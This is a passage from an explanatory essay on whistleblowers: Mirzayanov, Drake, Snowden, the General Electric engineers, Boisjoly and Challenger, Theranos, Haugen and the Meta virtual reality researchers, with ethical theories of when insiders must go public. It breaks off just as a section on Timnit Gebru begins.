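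Foreign pressure probably decided Mirzayanov's case. Will Englund, an American reporter whom the investigators had interrogated about it, writes that the United States and Germany were pressing Moscow and that the government was desperate for an excuse to drop it. It found one when Englund's interpreter, who had signed the record of the interrogation, said the record was inaccurate. Mirzayanov then sued the prosecutor's office and his old institute and won 30 million roubles, about $15,500, but he lost the award on appeal, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. He later moved to the United States.

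His disclosure had little effect on the weapons for a long time. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, opened for signature in 1993, but its lists of controlled chemicals did not name the new agents. Mirzayanov at first advised against ratifying the treaty, then strongly supported it. The agents, by then known as Novichok, became notorious in 2018, when someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty's members agreed to add them to the lists in 2019, 27 years after the article in *Moscow News*.

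### Thomas Drake and the inspector general

Thomas Drake was a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications for the United States. He thought the agency was wasting large sums on Trailblazer, a contractor-built system for sifting digital data, after rejecting ThinThread, a cheaper system of its own. He also believed that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the agency had begun to spy on Americans without the warrants the law required.

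Drake first went to his superiors. He told Jane Mayer, for her New Yorker article *The Secret Sharer* (2011), that an NSA lawyer had assured him the surveillance was legal and the White House had approved it. In September 2002, three retired colleagues, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained about the waste to the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from the agency. Diane Roark, a former congressional staff member, joined them. Drake, who still worked at the NSA, did not sign the complaint but gave the investigators documents and testimony.

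The watchdog largely agreed with them about the waste. Its December 2004 audit concluded that the NSA was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending over $1 billion, according to press reports. But the audit was secret, and the public received only a heavily redacted version in 2011. Drake, who thought nothing was changing, had meanwhile started talking to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He has always maintained he shared only unclassified information.

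In 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of all four complainants and then Drake's. They were looking for the source of a New York Times story about warrantless surveillance, but prosecutors never charged any of the five with that leak. In April 2010 they charged Drake with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act of 1917 for keeping classified documents at home. He faced up to 35 years in prison.

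In June 2011, days before the trial, the prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The judge, Richard Bennett, had ruled that the prosecutors could not hide as much of the classified evidence from the jury as they wished, and they had withdrawn several documents rather than show them in court. Bennett sentenced Drake to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and called the long delay between the search and the indictment "unconscionable".

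The government said it dropped the felony charges to protect secrets. Drake's defenders doubt that there was much to protect. J. William Leonard, who had overseen the classification system under President George W. Bush, examined one of the documents behind the charges for the defence and found nothing in it that deserved to be secret. The NSA had declassified the document soon after the indictment. Even so, Drake had lost his career, and he went to work in an Apple store.

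Drake had gone to a reporter as well as to the inspector general, so his prosecution can't be attributed to the complaint alone. But the complaint did not protect him, and it may have made his position worse. John Crane, then a senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped to identify Drake to prosecutors and had destroyed documents that might have helped his defence.

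### Edward Snowden and the phone records

Snowden said in 2015 that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. In 2013 he was 29 and working on NSA computer systems in Hawaii for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He copied a huge number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists. On 5 June the Guardian published the first of them, a secret court order that required a branch of Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA was collecting such records in bulk from major phone companies, most of them about people nobody suspected of anything.

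Within days of Edward Snowden's disclosures, prosecutors charged him with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act. He had already fled to Hong Kong. He then flew to Moscow, where he was stranded after the United States revoked his passport. Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship.

President Obama thought Snowden could have used official channels, and pointed out in August 2013 that he had signed a directive protecting intelligence whistleblowers before the leak. Snowden replied that he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials. The NSA found only one relevant email, in which Snowden asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a law passed by Congress, and they said it could not. He did not complain about surveillance in that email, and nobody has produced a written complaint from him.

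Contractors had less legal protection than Obama implied. A 1998 law allowed them, like employees, to take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but it did not ban retaliation. Obama's directive protected the jobs of employees but not those of contractors, and a new law protecting federal contractors excluded those who worked for the intelligence agencies. Snowden could lawfully have reported the programme, but his employer could have fired him for it.

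His concerns might also not have qualified under the 1998 law, which excludes differences of opinion about policy. Judges of the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved the phone records programme since 2006, and the intelligence committees of Congress knew about it. An inspector general could have sincerely told him that the programme was legal.

Other judges disagreed once they could examine the programme. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on this scale. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring the case because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order showed that the government was collecting its records. Months before the leak, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them.

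In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept them instead, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search for specific numbers or people. The agency gave up this narrower system in 2019. The following year, in *United States v. Moalin*, another appeals court found that the original programme had broken the law and might have been unconstitutional, though it upheld the convictions of the men who had challenged it.

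These rulings support Snowden's disclosure of the phone records but not necessarily the rest of what he took. The House Intelligence Committee (2016) concluded, in a report that both parties endorsed, that he had removed about 1.5 million documents. It said that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that many concerned military and intelligence programmes of great interest to foreign adversaries. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, disputed several of the committee's claims about Snowden, and much of its evidence of damage remains secret. But the committee has a point about the range of the material, and disclosing some of it may have done unjustified harm even if disclosing the phone records was justified.

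### The case for secrecy

The government's argument is strongest where disclosure would help an enemy. Once a target learns how an agency listens, it can change how it communicates, and the agency may lose the source permanently. An insider sees only part of an operation and may not know what a document would reveal to someone who has the other parts. About five million people had American security clearances in 2013. If each could publish whatever they thought the public should know, the government could keep very few secrets, and officials would lose control over decisions that voters had elected them to make. Snowden accepted part of this argument, since he asked journalists to choose what to publish instead of posting everything online.

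Critics reply that officials also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. After the war Szilard tried to publish his petition, and Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer told him that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. The public could not read the petition until 1958. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that before the Franck Report appeared in 1946, the army's censors had also removed purely political sentences that could not have helped an enemy build a bomb. In one, which Wellerstein could barely make out, the scientists feared that a surprise attack might make the United States look like a "nascent Germany".

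Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a programme works. After Snowden's leak, officials said that NSA surveillance had helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. A 2014 report on the phone records programme by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to the classified record, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The surveillance court had approved the collection after hearing arguments only from the government.

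The Espionage Act contains no public-interest defence, and judges have generally stopped leakers from telling juries why they leaked. Snowden has said he would return to the United States for a trial in which he could explain his reasons.

In 2014 Congress passed legal protections for intelligence employees who report to authorised recipients, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees, and in 2018 it extended them to contractors. A contractor in Snowden's position would now have some legal protection if he reported the phone records programme to those recipients, but they would already have been told that the programme was lawful.

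## What happened to engineers and laboratory staff who warned about rockets, reactors and blood tests?

An engineer at a private company can usually take a safety concern to a regulator without the risk of prison that Snowden faced when he went to the press. But she still has to persuade the regulator, and her chances depend heavily on whether anyone can check her claims.

### The General Electric engineers

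On 2 February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and told the press they would campaign against nuclear power. Time's *The San Jose Three* described them as middle managers, aged 44, 38 and 38, who had spent most of their working lives building and promoting reactors. They later advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*.

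Bridenbaugh made the most specific objection. He had been running General Electric's review of its Mark I containment, the leak-tight structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material if a pipe breaks. Many reactors have a very large shell in which the steam can expand. Such a shell was expensive for General Electric's type of reactor, so the company sold a smaller containment that relied on a pool of water. Bridenbaugh (1982) described the design in *Prepared Direct Testimony of Dale G. Bridenbaugh on Behalf of Suffolk County*. The reactor sits in a chamber called the dry well. Large vents run from there to a second chamber, the wet well, which holds the pool, and end several feet below the water's surface. If a pipe breaks, steam rushes through the vents and condenses in the water, which limits the pressure.

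General Electric had tested the idea between 1958 and 1962, but its designers did not allow for the force with which air and steam would hit the pool. A broken pipe would first drive the air in the dry well into the water and throw the water upwards. The steam that followed would condense unevenly and shake the vents and walls. Around 1971 or 1972, a release of steam through a safety valve at a German plant ruptured a plate in the wall of the pool. Similar releases damaged pipe supports at plants in Switzerland, Illinois and Alabama. Tests on a rig for a newer design then showed the effects of a broken pipe. In 1975, sixteen companies asked General Electric for help with a problem that affected 24 American reactors.

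Bridenbaugh feared that the impact "could tear the containment apart", he recalled in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011). He thought engineers could fix the flaw, but he wanted some of the plants shut down until the analysis was finished. General Electric and the plants' owners refused, so he left, according to Today.

His colleagues objected to much more than the containment. Gregory Minor (1976) argued in his resignation letter that reactors, their fuel and their waste were all unsafe, and that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 had shaken his faith in the safety systems. Time magazine was sceptical about the timing of the resignations. All three men belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, whose members had "a fervor about changing the world", according to one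 former member, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its discussions might have "sensitized" him to the dangers. The foundation's influence has no bearing on whether the pool could withstand the steam. A company spokesman denied that the men had ever raised any broad concern with management.

Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety official at the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended in *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (1972) that the agency discourage further use of such containments. His colleague Joseph Hendrie replied that the idea was attractive in some ways but "could well be the end of nuclear power". The public did not learn of this exchange until 1978.

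After the three engineers testified to Congress, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its outside advisers whether the engineers had raised anything new. *Working Group No. 4* (1976), the commission's transcript of a March 1976 hearing, records a General Electric manager saying that the industry's critics had not found "a single new issue", which he took as a sign that licensing worked well. His colleagues argued that reactors have wide safety margins, which give engineers time to study a newly discovered load while a plant keeps running. Owners had already increased the margin at Mark I plants by keeping the dry well at a higher pressure than the wet well.

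In *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, Dade Moeller (1976) answered for the advisers that they already knew of most of the issues but that six were new to them. The regulator's staff had examined four of the six, decided they were not a problem and never mentioned them to the advisers. Another concerned the sprays that cool the reactor core in an emergency. Swedish tests in 1974 had found that steam could narrow the cone of water from some nozzles. General Electric found the same in some of its own nozzles, but argued that the core would still get enough water because so many sprays overlap. The company had told the regulator's staff, but the minutes of their discussion that September never reached the advisers.

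So the manager was wrong about the advisers and mostly right about the regulator. He was also answering a different question from Bridenbaugh's, since engineers can know about a problem for years without fixing it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually accepted Bridenbaugh's technical point but not his remedy. Its *Mark I containment, short term program* concluded in 1977 that the plants could run safely for about two more years during further study. The commission exempted them from a normal structural safety requirement for that period. It completed the study in 1980, and owners had to make whatever changes their plants needed to restore the original safety margins. They strengthened steel structures and fitted devices that soften the entry of steam into the pool.

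A tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, and reporters remembered the three engineers because five of its six reactors had Mark I containments. Bridenbaugh believed that the plant's owner had fixed the flaws he identified. He told Today that nobody could call the disaster "a direct result" of the design, though he thought the Mark I less forgiving than some others. The tsunami had cut off the power for cooling, which is a different accident from a sudden blast of steam into the pool. But the disaster did expose a weakness that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been encouraging owners to address since 1989 by installing strong vents that could release pressure in an emergency. The commission made the vents compulsory only after Fukushima, and its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) cited the "relatively high probabilities"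 that these containments would fail if a core melted.

The men's political campaign also had mixed results. Californians rejected their initiative by about two to one in June 1976. However, state legislators had just passed a milder law, still in force, that bars new nuclear plants until there is a solution for the waste, according to *In Memoriam*, the Committee to Bridge the Gap's obituary of Bridenbaugh, who died in 2025.

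### Roger Boisjoly and the O-rings

Roger Boisjoly was an experienced engineer at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Workers assembled each booster from large steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the pressure at ignition was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the segments. If that ring failed, the second should have sealed the joint in the same way.

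But the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap. A squeezed ring had to spring back within a fraction of a second to stay in contact with the moving metal, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In a Thiokol test at 100°F (38°C), the ring never lost contact. At 75°F (24°C), it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

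In November 1981, inspectors found for the first time that hot gas had eroded a sealing ring, and nobody reported it at the review before the next flight, according to AmericaSpace's *A Catastrophe of the Highest Order* (2012). Boisjoly became alarmed after a launch in January 1985, the coldest until then, when the seals were at about 53°F (12°C). He found blackened grease between the two rings, which meant that gas had blown past the first.

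On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. The company had accepted continued shuttle flights while engineers looked for a solution to O-ring erosion, on the assumption that the erosion was tolerable. Boisjoly argued that a recent flight had disproved this, because the first O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and gas had eroded the second. If the same thing happened in a joint between booster segments, he wrote in the text reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. If it failed, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life".

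Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it. It did lead Thiokol to officially set up a team to work on the seals, but Boisjoly complained in his notebooks that the company paid the problem too little attention.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a freezing night at the launch site in Florida, and Thiokol's engineers expected the seals to be about 29°F (−2°C) by morning. They had less than an hour to prepare charts for a teleconference with NASA, according to Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, the seal temperature at the previous January's launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA official, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against it.

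Thiokol could have stopped the launch by refusing to change its advice. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then decided, without the engineers, to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation.

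NASA's managers reasonably questioned the evidence. The engineers' list of damaged flights showed no obvious link with cold, because gas had also blown past a seal on a launch at 75°F. The list omitted flights with no damage. When the presidential commission later included them, it found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Thiokol already had the data for this comparison, but nobody made it that night.

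Boisjoly also thought NASA was wrong to make the engineers prove that it was unsafe to fly, when contractors normally had to prove that it was safe.

Challenger lifted off the next morning. Smoke puffed from a joint in the right booster at ignition, and about a minute later a flame broke through. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

Boisjoly testified twice to the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan had appointed to investigate, and read out his memo on 25 February. Thiokol then cut him off from the redesign of the joint. Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) adds that colleagues shunned him and he had to leave. In 1988 a judge dismissed his claims against Thiokol, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He lectured on engineering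 ethics for years and died in 2012. Thiokol also demoted McDonald, who had testified too, but put him in charge of the redesign after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

### Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz at Theranos

Cheung and Shultz are the real whistleblowers most like the young researcher in fiction. Both joined Theranos, a Californian company, in 2013, soon after university. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state, sat on its board.

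Cheung worked in the laboratory that tested patients' blood. Laboratory staff check a machine by running a control sample whose true value they already know. Suppose a control contains 100 units of a hormone and a good machine's results have a standard deviation of 5 units. The laboratory might accept any result within two standard deviations, from 90 to 110. A good machine would then fail about 5% of its checks by chance. If a machine fails many more, staff should stop using it on patients until they find out why.

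Theranos's own machines failed far more often. In October 2014, 29% of their checks fell outside the company's own acceptable range, according to inspection findings reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited in Fortune (2016). Cheung had seen repeated failures months earlier. She later testified that colleagues deleted inconvenient readings until a machine passed.

Shultz found that the machines gave widely varying results when he tested the same blood repeatedly. He also looked at the company's trial of its syphilis test. According to John Carreyrou, the Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, the machines detected 65% of the infected samples on one run and 80% on another, but the company claimed 95% in its report.

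Cheung and Tyler Shultz both reported internally. Cheung went to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who asked what made her think she was qualified to judge, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*. He also told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep her job. Tyler Shultz wrote to Holmes and got a contemptuous reply from Balwani. He and Cheung took their concerns to George Shultz, but he believed the company. Both resigned in April 2014. By then, Tyler Shultz had also complained to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name.

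Carreyrou contacted Shultz and Cheung the following year. His first important source was Adam Rosendorff, the former laboratory director, who was older and more senior than either of them. According to Dark Daily, Carreyrou told NPR that he could not have broken the story without all three, and that it was "absolutely critical" to have Shultz and Cheung confirm it.

When Shultz went to his grandfather's house to discuss the matter, two Theranos lawyers were waiting upstairs with legal papers. They pressed him to sign a statement and name Carreyrou's other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. A stranger waited for Cheung outside her new job and handed her a letter from Theranos's lawyers that accused her of disclosing trade secrets and threatened to sue. The letter bore the address of a colleague she was staying with, which hardly anyone knew, so she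 concluded that someone was following her.

In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days and finished their on-site work in November. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions*, a letter to the company, describes the inspection as partly a "complaint survey" and warns of "immediate jeopardy", the agency's term for a serious threat to patients. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reports that 81 patients had received certain blood results without adequate quality control over six months.

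The inspectors made no finding on an allegation that an employee had deleted quality-control data, as Theranos pointed out. They may not have been able to check what Cheung and Shultz had seen, because the laboratory could not produce any quality-control records from before 15 May 2014, a few weeks after both had left. But FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* reported that the later records showed errors "far exceeding limits for a stable testing process". In July 2016 the agency moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. By then Theranos had voided two years of results from its own machines. The company shut down in 2018.

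Cheung testified at the trials of both Holmes and Balwani. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her on all four counts concerning patients, who had been the two young employees' main worry, and could not agree on three other counts. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts that July, including those about patients. Holmes received just over 11 years in prison and Balwani almost 13. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025.

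### When must an insider go public?

Was Boisjoly obliged to tell the world about the seals before the launch? The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known test for such cases. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* describes the principle behind this "standard theory": people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so at little cost to themselves. De George thinks that an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

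1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told their immediate superior.
3. If the superior does nothing effective, the employee has tried every other channel inside the company, as far as the board if possible.

Going public becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
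5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

On the night before the launch, Boisjoly clearly met conditions 1 and 2 of De George's test. He had argued with several vice presidents but had no time to go to the board. His charts had not convinced NASA, and a late call to a newspaper would hardly have stopped the countdown. So by this test he had no duty to go public that night, which seems right. It is harder to say whether he should have gone outside the company in the six months after his memo, but the obvious outsider to tell was NASA, which already knew about the erosion.

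Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that the standard theory fits the facts badly. Whistleblowers usually suffer badly for reporting, so a duty to prevent harm when doing so takes little sacrifice would rarely apply to them. Many also report wrongs, such as deception, that threaten no serious harm to the public, and many fail to prevent anything. Boisjoly's testimony, for example, could not save the crew, who were already dead by February 1986, but most people would say that he was right to testify.

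Davis therefore bases the duty on complicity. Employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily, the organisation is doing serious wrong, and their own work will contribute to that wrong if they keep quiet. Their belief in these things must be well grounded and true, but they do not have to expect success. This theory explains Boisjoly's testimony well. He was helping with Thiokol's own investigation, and if he had let his managers play down the engineers' opposition, he would have helped to mislead the commission.

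De George's defenders can reply that Boisjoly's testimony helped to prevent harm, because other crews would fly on the same boosters and Thiokol redesigned the joint before the next flight. They have a point, but he would surely have been right to tell the truth even if NASA had already scrapped the shuttle.

Davis's account also fits the motives of the General Electric engineers, since Minor wrote that he could not "be a part of" the industry. But under that account they were not clearly obliged to hold a press conference. They may have ended their complicity by resigning, and it is doubtful that running a plant during a safety review was a serious wrong, because regulators judged the risk acceptable. Under De George's test, they were at most permitted to speak, not obliged to, because they had no evidence that would have convinced an impartial observer to close the plants, and the company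 denied that they had used internal channels.

De George's test fits Cheung's case best. Unreliable results could harm patients, she had already raised the problem with her managers and a board member, and an inspector could check her claims against the laboratory's records and had the power to close it. Davis's theory can explain why Cheung stopped processing samples, since she was running the faulty tests herself. It explains her letter to the regulator less well, because she had left 17 months earlier and was no longer contributing to the wrong, although Theranos was still testing patients.

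## What happened to insiders at social media, software and robotics companies?

Erika Cheung could get a federal inspector to read a laboratory's quality-control records. No American agency inspected social media companies that way in 2021, so an insider who wanted outsiders to know how Facebook affected its users had to take the evidence out of the company herself. Most of it was research by company staff whose job was to study the product.

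### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen was a 37-year-old product manager with a Harvard MBA who had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she wrote that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had been radicalised online. She led product work on political misinformation and later moved to a team that countered espionage. She told senators that the decisive moment came after the 2020 election, when Facebook broke up its election-safety group and spread the staff around the company.

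Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages. She had needed no special access, because many of the documents were on internal platforms open to every employee, according to *Whistleblower to Senate*. She filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, and gave documents to Congress and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal began publishing its stories in September. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October, two days before she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

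No law plainly forbade a company to run an app that made some of its users unhappy, but securities law did forbid it to mislead shareholders. In her complaint to the SEC about teenagers' mental health, Haugen therefore argued that Facebook's public statements contradicted its private research. Securities law also protects people from retaliation for reporting to the SEC, but not for giving the same papers to a newspaper.

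Haugen blamed Facebook's structure and doubted that the company had ever set out to build something destructive, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). She said the teams responsible for growth worked apart from the teams responsible for safety and regularly undid their work. Her own counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, so it had little reason to build better tools for finding more.

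Facebook attacked Haugen's credentials. A spokeswoman pointed out that Haugen had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject. But Haugen was mainly presenting the findings of colleagues who did, and readers could judge those findings without trusting her. The objection would have been serious if she had relied on her own observations, as Roger Boisjoly did when he described blackened grease between two O-rings. It is stronger where she went beyond the documents. For example, Facebook's researchers had found that 5–6% of 14-year-olds admitted both that they could not control their use of Instagram and that it was harming their health or schoolwork. Haugen told the senators that the true rate of addiction was probably far higher, which is plausible but was her own inference.

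### What the studies of teenagers showed

Senator Marsha Blackburn read out some of the figures at the hearing. On Instagram, which Facebook owns, 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys experienced "negative social comparison", meaning they compared themselves with others and felt worse. Of the girls who did, 52% said images related to beauty were the cause. The Journal had reported another finding, that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

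These studies mostly asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them. A girl may be right, but she cannot know how she would have felt without the app. Girls who are already unhappy may also use it more. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some teenagers to stop using Instagram and compare them with the rest.

Facebook made this point in its reply, and added that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. It also said that the Journal had picked out the bad news. The company had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and for all of them except body image, the girls who struggled with the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

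The Journal and Facebook also used different denominators. The Journal reported that among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers in the survey. Both figures can be correct, but even the lower one is not reassuring, because about 22 million American teenagers were using Instagram every day, and half of one per cent of them would be 110,000 people.

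Haugen testified that Facebook's staff had also run a test that did not depend on teenagers' opinions. Instagram's software favours posts that are likely to get a reaction, and in the test its recommendations moved from innocent topics such as healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office got a similar result with a fake account that showed an interest in extreme dieting. These tests show that the software can lead a user to dangerous material, but not how many users it leads there or how many of them fall ill.

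Haugen's documents were therefore better evidence of what Facebook knew than of how much harm it had done. The company's researchers had warned about the problem and, according to Blumenthal, had recommended that Instagram stop promoting accounts known to encourage body comparison. That August, he and Blackburn had written to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to ask about the safety of children and teenagers, and they considered the answer evasive. A week before Haugen's testimony, Facebook's head of safety told the same subcommittee that the research was "not a bombshell".

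### What legislatures and courts did with the material

Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram in September 2021, shortly after the Journal's first stories. It renamed itself Meta the following month.

Congress moved much more slowly. Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against certain harms to children. The Senate passed it as part of a package in 2024, by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not. In June 2026 the House passed its own package without the duty of care, by 267 votes to 117, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026). Blumenthal and Blackburn called the House package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability", and its prospects in the Senate were unclear. Britain and the European Union have passed broader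 laws on online platforms, but both had published their drafts before Haugen went public.

Her disclosure had more effect in the courts. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opened an investigation after the Journal's stories, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. They accused it of designing features to hook children, misleading the public about the dangers and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The states' lawyers could demand internal documents from Meta, so they did not have to rely on the ones Haugen had chosen.

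Two juries ruled against Meta in other cases in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. A day later in Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers had shown the jury documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described their efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers as users. She won $6 million, with Meta owing the larger share. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

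The states' own trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified, and agreed to pay 47 states up to about $17 billion over ten years. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety measures and making payments of their own. Even the full sum would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

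The changes to the product may matter more. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also stop showing these users how many likes a post has. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. This gives outsiders a regular way to learn some of what they learned from Haugen's leak in 2021.

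Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which ended the trial before the jury could decide whether Meta's designs had caused the harm. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers doubted whether restrictions like those in the settlement would survive a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them.

Haugen can claim much of the credit for this. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the investigation back to the 2021 newspaper reports. Other insiders also helped, including Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, who told the Oakland jury that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. Almost five years passed between the first story and the settlement, so girls who were 14 when Haugen testified were adults by the time Meta agreed to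 limit minors' hours.

### Jason Sattizahn, Cayce Savage and the missing research

Six current and former Meta employees alleged in September 2025 that the company, after being embarrassed by its own research, had stopped its researchers from writing down anything that could embarrass it. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September.

Both had studied the users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, which let people meet as animated figures in a shared space and talk by voice. Sattizahn left Meta in 2024 after six years. Savage, who has a graduate degree in experimental psychology, worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. They said that lawyers monitored researchers and that the company edited or destroyed reports. Savage said the company had explicitly told her not to study the kinds of harm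 children were experiencing, according to WRTV's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*.

Sattizahn's most specific allegation was about an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the boy's account, according to PBS (2025).

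Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on "selectively leaked internal documents". In a statement quoted by Fox News, it said there had never been a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on issues including young people's safety and well-being. It also argued that privacy rules require companies to delete data from children under 13 if a parent has not consented. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn told senators that Meta's responses were "dishonest, at best".

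The number of studies is weak evidence against Savage's complaint. A company could approve 180 studies and still steer each of them away from the worst questions, so her complaint could be true even without a blanket ban. The privacy argument is stronger, but whether it covers the German interview depends on who was speaking and what the family had agreed to.

Haugen could show people the research. Sattizahn and Savage also had internal documents, but part of their case was that other evidence no longer existed or had never been collected, which is much harder to prove. If they are right, Meta's reaction to the earlier leak also made it harder for its own managers to learn what was happening to children using its headsets.

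### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

Researchers can also clash with an employer over work they intend to publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. She was well known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men.

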